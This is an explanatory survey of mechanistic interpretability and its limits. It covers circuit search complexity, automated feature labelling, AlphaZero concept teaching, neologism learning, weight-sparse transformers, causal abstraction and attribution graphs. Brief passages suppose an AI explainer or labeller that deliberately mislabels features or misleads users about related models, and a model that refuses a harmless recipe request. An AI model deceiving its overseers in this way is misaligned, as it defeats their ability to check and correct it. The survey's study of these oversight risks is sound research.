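The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group in California, wants to avoid this by looking for formal explanations that lead to an estimate instead of a guarantee. Its researchers presume that quantities are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Suppose a model does something harmful only when two features are active together, and each is active on one prompt in 1,000. If the features are independent, both are active on one prompt in a million. If the researchers then learn that both features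 appear only in legal documents, which make up 1% of prompts, and that each is active in a tenth of those, the estimate rises a hundredfold to 1% × 10% × 10%, or one prompt in 10,000.

An explanation of this type is a collection of such facts, which a program turns into an estimate. Nobody has to read the collection, which could have millions of entries. In 2024 the centre proposed scoring explanations by adding the surprise that remains to the information the explanation itself contains, which resembles the sum in Suzuki and Wang's theorem. But here a long explanation is acceptable if it reduces the surprise by more than the information it adds. A person does lose any protection against facts missing from the collection. If nobody had noticed the legal documents, the estimate would have stayed at one in a million and looked just as reliable.

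### What machines cannot search

Both labelling and proof depend on finding the parts of a model that matter. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, asked how hard that search is for any method, whether a person or a machine uses it. They studied two problems on a simple type of network that also forms part of most language models. The first is to decide whether the network contains a circuit, no larger than a given size, that produces the same output as the whole network on one input. The second is to decide whether it contains a single circuit within that size that does so on every input.

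Trying every combination of neurons soon becomes hopeless as networks and circuits grow. A network with 100 neurons contains about 17 trillion possible circuits of ten neurons. A computer testing one million circuits per second could test them all in 200 days. For circuits of 20 neurons in a network of 200, the same computer would need about 51 trillion years.

A cleverer method might avoid trying them all, but Adolfi and colleagues proved that both problems are NP-hard. A method that always solved them quickly could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. One of these problems is finding a group of people in a large crowd who all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues show how to build a network from any such crowd, with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each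 other, and two more. A circuit of 12 neurons can do what the network does exactly when the crowd contains four people who all know one another. The circuit has four neurons for the people, six for the pairs among them, and the extra two. Anyone who could quickly find the smallest circuit could therefore quickly find the group.

Accepting a circuit that is only nearly the smallest doesn't avoid this problem. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, if the standard conjectures hold, no fast method can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, or get as close as one likes in percentage terms.

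These results describe the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to analyze. The networks in the proofs encode puzzles chosen to be hard, whereas a model trained on language may have repeated and well-separated parts of the kind Olah describes. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that researchers use what they know about a network's structure to find fast methods. Researchers can also use a circuit that isn't the smallest, but small circuits are especially useful to a human reader. An automated method that returns a circuit of 40 parts cannot, in general, show that no circuit of four would work.

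A circuit can be easier to check than to find. Once a machine has proposed one, a single run shows whether it gives the right output on one input. This favours having machines search and people, or simple programs, check. The advantage shrinks when the claim covers every input, since checking it directly may take a separate run for each.

### Trusting the explainer

Hardwig pointed out that a chain of trust has to end with somebody who has the evidence. He could ask other doctors whether his cardiologist was good, but he would then be relying on them, so he would only have "extended and refined this reliance". When one model labels features, a second scores the labels and a third selects the results that deserve attention, the chain may never reach a person.

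He also thought a layman has a few good reasons to reject what an expert tells him: the expert may have an interest in the answer, may be lying, or may be covering for colleagues. These faults matter less among experts, because their peers will discover them. A person who relies on an AI system to explain another AI system is in the layman's position. If the two systems come from the same developer and learned from similar data, they may share blind spots. A system that is concealing something might even give misleading descriptions of related systems' features. Patel and colleagues checked that their results held up with different judges, which helps against one model's quirks but not against a fault all the judges share.

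Checking a sample of labels by hand can miss many errors. Suppose a person checks 300 labels, chosen at random from those for the 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, and all 300 are right. She can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the labels are wrong, but 1% would be 300,000 errors. If the labelling system had deliberately mislabelled only ten features, the chance that her sample included even one of them would be about one in 10,000.

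The chain can end in something better than another model's opinion, such as a proof checker, which is a short program that people can read, or an intervention, which is an experiment on the model itself. For example, anyone can see whether switching off the Texas features makes "Austin" less likely. But an intervention tests only the effects that people would predict from the label. If the same features also did something in an unrelated context, the experiment with Dallas would not reveal it.

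When Wiblin asked Olah in 2021 about automating the analysis of circuits, Olah called it "not my favorite option", partly because he liked the idea of humans understanding things. He was also nervous about combining immature ideas from AI alignment with immature ideas about circuits, since each would add points of failure, but he thought automation was a good fallback. Researchers have since made labelling routine, so one of those ideas is more mature now, but combining them still adds points of failure. If a pipeline has five stages and each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five are right only 77% of the time.

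Even when machines do the intermediate work, a person has to take in the result. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia, which would have taken a researcher at least 1,000 hours by hand. Another model, GPT-5.4, rated how interesting each resulting graph was, using criteria the researchers had written. The researchers looked at the ten it rated highest and found two worth reporting. In one, Gemma had completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the passage had not mentioned water. The model seemed to be planning ahead, since it went on to name the Flathead River. A researcher who spent an afternoon picking graphs at random would probably not have found this. But the researchers did not read the other 990 graphs, and any of them could have contained a fault that the criteria did not describe.

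## The view that people or models can be changed to close the gap

Some researchers would rather change the human mind or the AI model than divide the work among teams or machines. One proposal is to teach people patterns that so far exist only in machines, so that a person can treat a complicated computation as one chunk. Another is to train models whose circuits are small enough to read.

### Teaching grandmasters a machine's ideas

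AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people don't have and tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025.

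AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations of the game. For each position, the search selects one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept often explains this choice and corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. They therefore used a program to look for a direction that gives a higher reading at each step of the selected line than at the same step of the rejected ones.

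Suppose a layer has three activations. The preferred line produces (3, 1, 2) and then (4, 0, 2), while a rejected line produces (1, 1, 2) and then (1, 3, 2). The direction (1, 0, 0) separates them because its values are 3 and 4 on the preferred line but 1 and 1 on the rejected line. Other directions would also work, so the program favours directions whose components are mostly zero, which keeps out irrelevant information.

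Many of the resulting candidates applied to only one position or matched something people already knew. The researchers narrowed them down in three ways:

- **Late learning.** They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in its training.
- **Teachability.** They tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from example positions and apply it to new ones. The student had to start out agreeing with the teacher's move less than 20% of the time. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
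- **Novelty.** They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its direction more accurately. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

Fewer than two candidates in 100 survived the last two stages.

The grandmasters included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, and Dommaraju Gukesh, who became world champion in 2024. Each first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The numbers of puzzles below follow from the percentages and the design:

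| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All four grandmasters improved, raising their combined score from 13 to 24 out of 52, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. More importantly, the study had no comparison group of players who practised on unrelated AlphaZero positions. A grandmaster who had learned only that AlphaZero often avoids the natural move might have improved too. Schut and colleagues did make this comparison for their student networks, which learned a concept much better from examples of it than from random positions. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because some mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

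In one puzzle, the natural move puts a bishop on a good square at once. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to a different square, where it provokes an enemy pawn to advance, and then retreats it to the natural one. The pawn's advance weakens the defence around the enemy king, so that in one line White can give up its queen for a knight and a bishop four moves later and still stand better. The grandmaster chose the natural move, and called AlphaZero's "clever" after seeing its analysis. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that human players already provoke pawns in this way, but suggest that doing so to prepare the queen sacrifice was new. This player solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

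Another grandmaster seems not to have learned a concept that involved giving up material for space. Schut and colleagues mapped how this concept related to familiar ones, such as king safety and active rooks, and found many connections. A concept may be harder to learn if it depends on many others at once, although one failure is little evidence for that.

The study gives reasonable, though not conclusive, evidence that experts can learn some patterns from a machine that the machine was not taught by people. It gives much less evidence that people can learn to understand the machine itself. The concepts came from layers such as one with 16,384 activations, and the grandmasters learned to recognise a pattern on the board without learning how the network computes it. They could also relate the new pattern to a lifetime of chess, and nobody has comparable experience of the inside of a language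 model.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without names for them. Been Kim, who worked on the chess study, thinks people will need names to discuss such concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for concepts that machines have and people lack, and for human concepts that machines misunderstand.

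They argue that a successful word has a useful level of detail. "Doomscrolling" is specific enough to be informative and general enough to come up often, and it saves people from describing the habit every time. They think a complete account of a model's circuits would be too detailed to serve the same purpose. They point out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, but still do not understand its behaviour well.

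Training a new word into a model changes very little of it. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add an embedding for the new word and write prompts that use the word, such as a request for a tiramisu recipe followed by "Give me a [new word] answer." They pair each prompt with one response that fits the intended meaning and one that doesn't. Training adjusts only the new embedding, to make the first response more likely than the second. The model's other parameters stay fixed, so a user who leaves out the word gets the original model.

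In one test, Hewitt and his co-authors asked Google's Gemma to guess a whole number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses would include a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time, compared with 69% for ten truly random guesses. A new word for "diverse" made Gemma's guesses much more varied. Another new word helped it write answers of a requested length, which it had consistently failed to do.

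Both of those words communicated a human concept to the model. To learn a concept from the model, the researchers had Gemma score its own responses and trained a new word for "good" on the ones it scored highest and lowest. When they used the word to ask for an "extremely good" recipe, the response was effusive. When they asked for an "extremely not good" one, Gemma refused to give a recipe at all. On average, Gemma rated the first kind of response 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2. The word revealed something about Gemma's standards, but people could then say in ordinary English that Gemma scores flowery answers higher than refusals.

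A model can sometimes supply such a description itself. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven behaviours, such as flattering the user or answering in one sentence. On average, a word closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples. When the researchers asked Gemma what each word meant and put its description in the prompt in place of the word, the descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average. But for a word that made Gemma overuse "like", the description closed only 32% of the gap while the word closed all of it, so a person who relied on the description would have missed most of the word's effect.

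Gemma also gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from about 43 sentences to 16, although the synonym had looked like a mistake. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym.

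A person could easily memorise that "lack" means "brief" to these models and then predict what they will do, but the word would be a chunk with no further content to unpack. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it. They do think a new word has the advantage of looking unfamiliar. Researchers who call a neuron a "sentiment neuron", by contrast, may assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment.

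The method also adds little when people can already say what they want. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained two words into the open model Mistral 7B. A word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and a plain instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the word closed 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. When Park and colleagues used both words together, the score for suitability to children dropped to 23.4%.

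The drop matters because a small vocabulary can express many ideas when its words are combined. If a word's effect changes unpredictably beside another word, a person who learns ten new words may also have to learn the effects of all 45 pairs. However, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues found that their words combined quite well, and better still after training on more varied prompts. Park and colleagues used only one form of prompt, which may explain their result.

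These experiments measured how a model's output changed, not whether a person understood the model better. Most also began with concepts people already had. The proposal is most interesting for concepts people cannot yet describe, but it has had little testing on them.

### Models that teach their users

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should teach people about itself in conversation. Like a good teacher, the model would keep track of what the user knows and misunderstands, offer explanations before being asked, and adjust them as the conversation went on.

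One proposal borrows an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought people learn best from tasks they can't quite manage alone but can with help. In one imagined case, a chess program detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term positional play. It sets puzzles that lead from sacrifices to positional play until the player grasps a concept that humans have no name for.

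A tutor could ease the load on working memory by introducing a few items at a time and waiting until the student has formed them into a chunk before adding more. The writer of an explanation has to guess where readers will get stuck. But even a good tutor cannot split up a computation in which a dozen features matter jointly, and learning still takes the student's time. Kim and colleagues report no experiment, so nobody knows how much such teaching would help. They suggest testing whether the student can predict the model's behaviour in new cases, or whether a chess player's rating rises.

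The proposal also depends on the model, as the teacher, being able and willing to explain itself accurately. A model may not know why it behaves as it does, just as native speakers can produce grammatical sentences without being able to state the rules. It may also be willing to mislead. Kim and colleagues accept that conversation could miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and recommend examining the model's internals directly when the stakes are high. They also suggest combining the two methods. Researchers could alter a model's activations while questioning it, much as surgeons talk to a patient during brain surgery, and look for contradictions between its answers and what they had changed. This check would still require some ability to read the activations.

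### Models with few connections

Developers can make a model easier to read by deciding beforehand what its parts will mean. In a concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described in 2020, one part of the network scores named properties of a photographed bird, such as its wing colour, and another part identifies the species from those scores alone. People can correct a score and see whether the answer changes. But somebody has to choose the concepts (the bird model had 112), and a score can carry information that its name doesn't suggest. Listing the concepts that a general language model needs would be much harder.

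Researchers at OpenAI instead limit the number of connections and let training determine what the parts mean. In an ordinary, or dense, language model, nearly every parameter has some effect, so each neuron is connected to thousands of others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models on Python code while forcing most of the parameters to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

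After each training step, their program keeps the parameters with the largest magnitudes in each table and sets the rest to zero. If a table contains 0.9, −0.2, 0.1, −0.7, 0.3 and 0.05, and the quota is two, the program keeps only 0.9 and −0.7. The quota starts high and shrinks over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in 1,000 ends up nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many others, which discourages superposition.

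The researchers then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue code. They gave an on-off switch to every neuron and every channel (a slot through which layers pass numbers to each other). A program learned which switches to leave on, balancing mistakes on the task against the number of parts in use. Parts that were off stayed fixed at their average activation, so they carried no information about the current prompt.

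On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. The model could still do a task when Gao and colleagues froze everything outside the circuit for that task, and did much worse when they froze only the circuit.

### A circuit that fits in the head

One of the tasks is to close a piece of quoted text in Python. If the text began with a double quotation mark, it has to end with one, and likewise for a single mark. The circuit works as follows:

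1. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks. It is positive for both kinds.
2. Another neuron in that layer identifies the kind. It is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. In a later layer, an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.
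4. A positive signal there makes a double mark more likely, and a negative signal makes a single mark more likely.

Suppose the text so far is an opening double quotation mark followed by "hello" and "world". In simplified numbers, the detector and the other neuron both output 1, 0 and 0 at the three positions. The head puts all its weight on the first position and copies the 1, so the model predicts a double mark. If the opening mark had been single, the head would have copied −1.

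The full diagram has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Working memory has room for three to five items, too few for 12 unrelated nodes, but these nodes form a short chain that a person can remember as "find the mark, read its kind, copy it". Each step relates only two or three quantities, and a reader can unpack any step to see its parameters. At the average ratio of 16, a dense model's version would have around 144 connections.

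The second circuit decides whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. More text can dilute the average, so the researchers predicted that the model would close too few brackets on long nested lists, and it did. Suppose the threshold is 0.075. A nested list with two opening brackets in 20 words or symbols averages 0.1, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 40 words or symbols, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should close only one. The researchers could also trick the model into closing a simple list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before it.

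This is strong evidence of understanding, because the explanation predicted errors that the researchers had not used in finding it. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so people can learn something about ordinary models by studying readable ones, at least when both are small and the task is simple.

The diagrams still leave things out. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Some of its parts also respond to other things in ordinary code, so the explanation covers only what they do in this task. The simplified diagram of the bracket circuit has 7 nodes and 4 connections, but the circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model. The simplified account also omits 59 other neurons and channels, which have 1,217 more connections. Gao and colleagues doubt that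 anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing the task. They examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero parameters in these models make sense without a task to guide the researcher, far more than in dense models. This could make it easier to find circuits that nobody had thought to look for. But a person who understood each parameter would still have to work out which ones act together, because one parameter can have different roles in different circuits.

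### From the readable model to the one in use

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Making a model sparser without changing its total number of parameters makes it easier to read but less capable. Adding parameters while keeping the number of non-zero ones fixed improves both readability and capability, but the researchers have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. They expect some efficiency gains but think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. They hope to reach about the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

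Gao and colleagues also expect that, even if their method worked well, complex behaviour in more capable models would produce extremely large circuits, and that people might need AI systems to make sense of them. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) already develops predictive models that are meant to be easy for language models to interpret, and leaves whether people can read them to future studies. Such designs may not help people if people and language models need different things.

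As an alternative to replacing dense models, the OpenAI team proposes using a sparse model to help understand an existing dense one. They train the sparse model alongside the dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each stage of the computation. The training rewards correct outputs even when one model starts the computation and the other finishes it.

To test this, the researchers gave a small dense model text that began with a double quotation mark. They found the part of the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, set its activation to the value for a single mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

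The experiment suggests that both models represent the kind of mark in ways that a bridge can match, but it does not show that the dense model computes it with the same few connections. Two programs can reach the same intermediate result through different steps, and the bridges compare the results passed between stages, not how each stage computes them. The dense model also had only four layers, and the researchers call these findings preliminary.

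Gao and colleagues suggest that developers of a much larger model could train a bridged sparse model only on narrow subjects that matter for safety, such as deception or the refusal of harmful requests. This would take less computing power than explaining the whole model, but the sparse model would learn to imitate the large one only on the kinds of prompt the developers had thought to include.

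## How much is lost when an explanation is cut to human size

Olah expects the parts of a model to combine into larger units with little loss. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect that any explanation short enough to use will leave out the cases that matter most. They disagree partly about how quickly an explanation loses accuracy as researchers shrink it, which is a question of fact. Every simplification leaves something out, so answering that question requires a way to tell a good simplification from a bad one.

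### When a simplification is correct

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple account of a complicated system is correct. The account has a few variables, each corresponding to a part of the system, and it is correct if changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding part. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a network that adds three whole numbers between 0 and 9.

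A person might add the first two numbers and then add the third, so perhaps the network does too. If so, some group of neurons represents the sum of the first two. Researchers can test a candidate group by moving its activity from one calculation to another:

1. Run the network on 4, 5 and 6, and record the group's activity. If the account is correct, this activity represents 9.
2. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the group's activity with the recording.
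3. Check the answer. The network would normally answer 6, but it should now answer 9 + 3 = 12.

Other answers would suggest other mechanisms. If the neurons represented only the first number, the answer would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If they represented the total of all three and the network just passed it on, the answer would be 15. If they played no part, it would still be 6.

Geiger and colleagues call this test an interchange intervention. The test proves the account only if every swap gives the predicted answer, and with 1,000 possible inputs there are a million ways to choose the two calculations. The swaps use only activity that the network itself produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that this may be more natural for neural networks than setting arbitrary values.

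An account that passed every test would still leave out a great deal. It would reduce the network's many connections to two additions and omit how the neurons combine 4 and 5. But a reader who used it to predict the effect of changing the first sum would never be wrong. An explanation can therefore be both tiny and accurate if its variables correspond to real parts of the network.

Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on language, using a version of BERT they had trained to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example that "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". BERT was right about 88% of the time on a difficult test. The swaps showed that it partly followed a procedure that compares matching phrases and then combines the results. An older type of network, which scored 46%, showed no such structure. The researchers had the unusual advantage of knowing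 which procedure to look for, because it had generated the correct answers in the dataset.

Most accounts of a trained model will be only partly right. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to cover degrees of faithfulness. One way to score an account is by the share of swaps whose outcome it predicts. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies this score to GPT-2 small as it adds three numbers. In one account the model keeps the numbers separate, in three others it has added one pair, and in the last it has the total. Combining partly faithful accounts can describe the model more accurately, but the reader then has to remember several accounts instead of one.

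An account can also pass these tests by specifying very little. "The network turns inputs into the right outputs" has one step, and no swap inside the network could contradict it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) measures how much an account leaves open as the greatest difference in internal activity between any two circuits that fit it. The difference is zero when the account is the complete circuit, because nothing else fits, and as large as it can be when the account is a single step from input to output, because every circuit with the right outputs fits. A useful explanation has to be much smaller than the circuit without leaving nearly everything open.

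### From a prompt to a graph

Researchers who study a large language model usually have no existing explanation to test. Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in March 2025, offer a way to find one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer research model completes with "DAG".

The first step is to train a replacement model. It keeps the original's attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, but replaces the neurons in the other layers with features. Each feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to all later layers. The features are trained to reproduce the neurons' output, with a penalty for having many features active at once. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active at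 each word or piece of a word.

This replacement predicted the same next word as the original on only half of a set of test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement by adding back the difference between the features' output and the neurons' output. They also fix the attention layers to behave as they did in the original. The corrected version then gives the same answer as the original on that prompt, but the added differences appear in the graph as "error nodes", which influence later features and have no explanation themselves.

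The graph has a node for each active feature at each position, and nodes for the words of the prompt, the errors and the likely next words. An edge shows the direct effect of one node on another, which is the first node's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection. Suppose a feature for "Digital" has an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.6 to a feature that promotes the letter D. A feature for acronyms has an activity of 1 and a connection of 0.3 to the same D feature, and an error node contributes −0.2. The D feature then receives 1.2 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.3 and becomes active if this total exceeds its threshold.

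A graph is easier to read than its size suggests because the contributions add up. A reader can consider them one at a time, unlike the interacting variables in Halford's experiment. But they add up only because the researchers have fixed the attention layers. As a result, the sums hold for only one prompt, and the graph cannot explain why attention behaved as it did.

### From 236 nodes to 27

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To shrink it, a program estimates each node's influence on the answer through every path and keeps the most influential ones, which together account for about 80% of the total. It then prunes the edges in a similar way. This typically leaves one node in ten and about one edge in 500. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which Ameisen and colleagues consider too much to interpret at once.

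They published four versions of one graph, for a prompt about another invented organisation's acronym. The last column follows from the other figures:

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score | Score lost per node removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 | – |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 | 0.0004 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 0.0016 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 | 0.0043 |

The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from identified sources, with more weight on the nodes that matter more to the answer. Errors and pruned nodes count as unidentified. In the smallest graph, 42% of the weighted input comes from these unidentified sources, which the reader cannot see.

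The first cut removes 99 nodes but lowers the score by only 0.04, so a large part of the graph contributes very little. The next two cuts lower it by 0.13 and 0.12, although the last removes only 28 nodes. Some increase in the loss per node is inevitable, because the program removes the least influential nodes first, but the loss rises about tenfold while the graph is still almost seven times larger than four items. If it then stayed at 0.0043 per node, a four-node graph would score about 0.48. The true score would probably be lower, since the most influential nodes are removed last.

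A completeness score can also make an explanation look better than it is, because it averages the share of input explained at each link. If a chain from the prompt to the answer has three links, and identified sources supply 80% of the input at each, the completeness score is 0.8, but only 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of the influence on the answer traces all the way back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues measure this end-to-end share with a separate replacement score. On one prompt, two types of replacement model had nearly the same completeness, 0.80 and 0.78, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. For two circuits that name capitals, whose features a program had grouped by fixed rules, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports a similar gap, with an average completeness of 0.83 and an average replacement score of 0.53.

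The replacement model whose features can contribute to many layers was more complete than the one that confines each feature to a single layer. This design also shortens the chains. For a prompt about capitals, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 in the single-layer model. Shorter chains are easier to follow but can misrepresent the mechanism. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer model showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, whereas the multi-layer model reduced the repeated steps to features in the first layer. If the original model also works through mutual reinforcement, the shorter graph is wrong about how the original model reaches "Denmark", not just less detailed.

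Neither score measures whether a person has understood the graph or whether the feature labels are right. A graph of 27 nodes has up to 351 pairs to consider, compared with six for four items. A reader can follow some of those relations one at a time, but would need fewer units to think about the whole graph at once.

### Grouping by hand

Ameisen and colleagues shorten explanations by grouping features into supernodes. In the "DAG" example, three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalization. Only the first letter matters for the acronym, so the researchers treat the three features as one. They generally want the features in a group to promote one another and to push later features in the same direction. The simplified explanation is that "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each supply a letter.

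27 nodes could be sorted into four groups of about seven. Whether this loses anything important depends on how similar the nodes in each group are. On a prompt asking which sport Michael Jordan plays, one group contained features for Jordan, features for other celebrities, and a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". The features play a common role on this prompt, but a reader who remembered only the group's label would be badly wrong about when some of them are active.

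Nobody knows how much the finished diagrams lose. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score them because they leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as features indicating that a prompt is about maths. The score of 0.58 therefore applies to 27 separate nodes, not to a diagram that a reader could keep in mind. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, and describes its diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

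The labels lose detail even before anyone groups the features. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled many features for simple addition, where they could check every two-digit sum. They expect labels such as "harmful request" to leave out finer distinctions, but nobody can list every case to check. GPT-5 mini's labels are also short phrases, so they probably lose detail.

### What the interventions confirm

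A graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to test it against the original model. In the acronym example, they reversed the activity of the "Digital" features. This weakened the features that promote "DA" as the start of the answer, as expected from the graph.

A more demanding test is similar to the swap in the adding network. Lindsey and colleagues took the California features from a prompt about Oakland and substituted them for the Texas features in the prompt about Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Suppressing the Texas features could make "Austin" less likely for many reasons, but a swap is unlikely to produce a specific new answer by accident. At least some mechanisms therefore have very short explanations, such as "find the state, then find its capital", that predict the result of an experiment.

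Ameisen and colleagues are careful about how much their other interventions prove. Suppose the graph shows that A activates B and B activates C. With attention fixed, reducing A will almost automatically reduce B, because they calculated the edge from A to B from the model's own connections. The effects on C and on the answer are the informative results. They also usually changed whole groups of features, looked only at the direction of the effect, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

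Their broader tests were less favourable than the case studies. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. The researchers also made the same change in both models. One layer later, the resulting changes had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers, so a prediction about the next step is much safer than one about the end of a long chain.

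### Losses that a better memory would not fix

Attribution graphs also miss some things for reasons unrelated to human limits. Researchers understood the small circuit that completes "Zelda" with "Marsh" years before these graphs existed. Yet on a similar prompt about an Aunt Sally, the graph shows only that the model output "Sally" because "Sally" had appeared earlier. It omits the interesting step, how attention selected the right word, because the method takes attention as given. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature on the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

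Other mechanisms are hidden in the error nodes. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, even 30 million features failed to reproduce about 22% of the neurons' output, by the researchers' measure. The errors are larger on some prompts than on others. When the researchers gave the model a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace why the model refused. A safety researcher might care more about this prompt than about prompts that ask for state capitals.

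The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher has to know what suppressed the "unable to answer" features. Tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt, so the researcher needs some way to choose which ones to examine. Lindsey's team did this by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

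Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from these successes. Even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of both papers, reports that the analysis takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. We can't tell from the low success rate how often human memory was the obstacle, because even a reader with a perfect memory would fail to understand graphs that leave out the model's attention and contain large errors.

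However, size is clearly one obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues list complexity among their method's main limitations. They designed the method to reduce the mental effort of understanding a circuit, but still found it hard to turn a graph into a succinct story. Lindsey and colleagues call the model's complexity their most consistent finding, and write that describing it faithfully apparently requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph".

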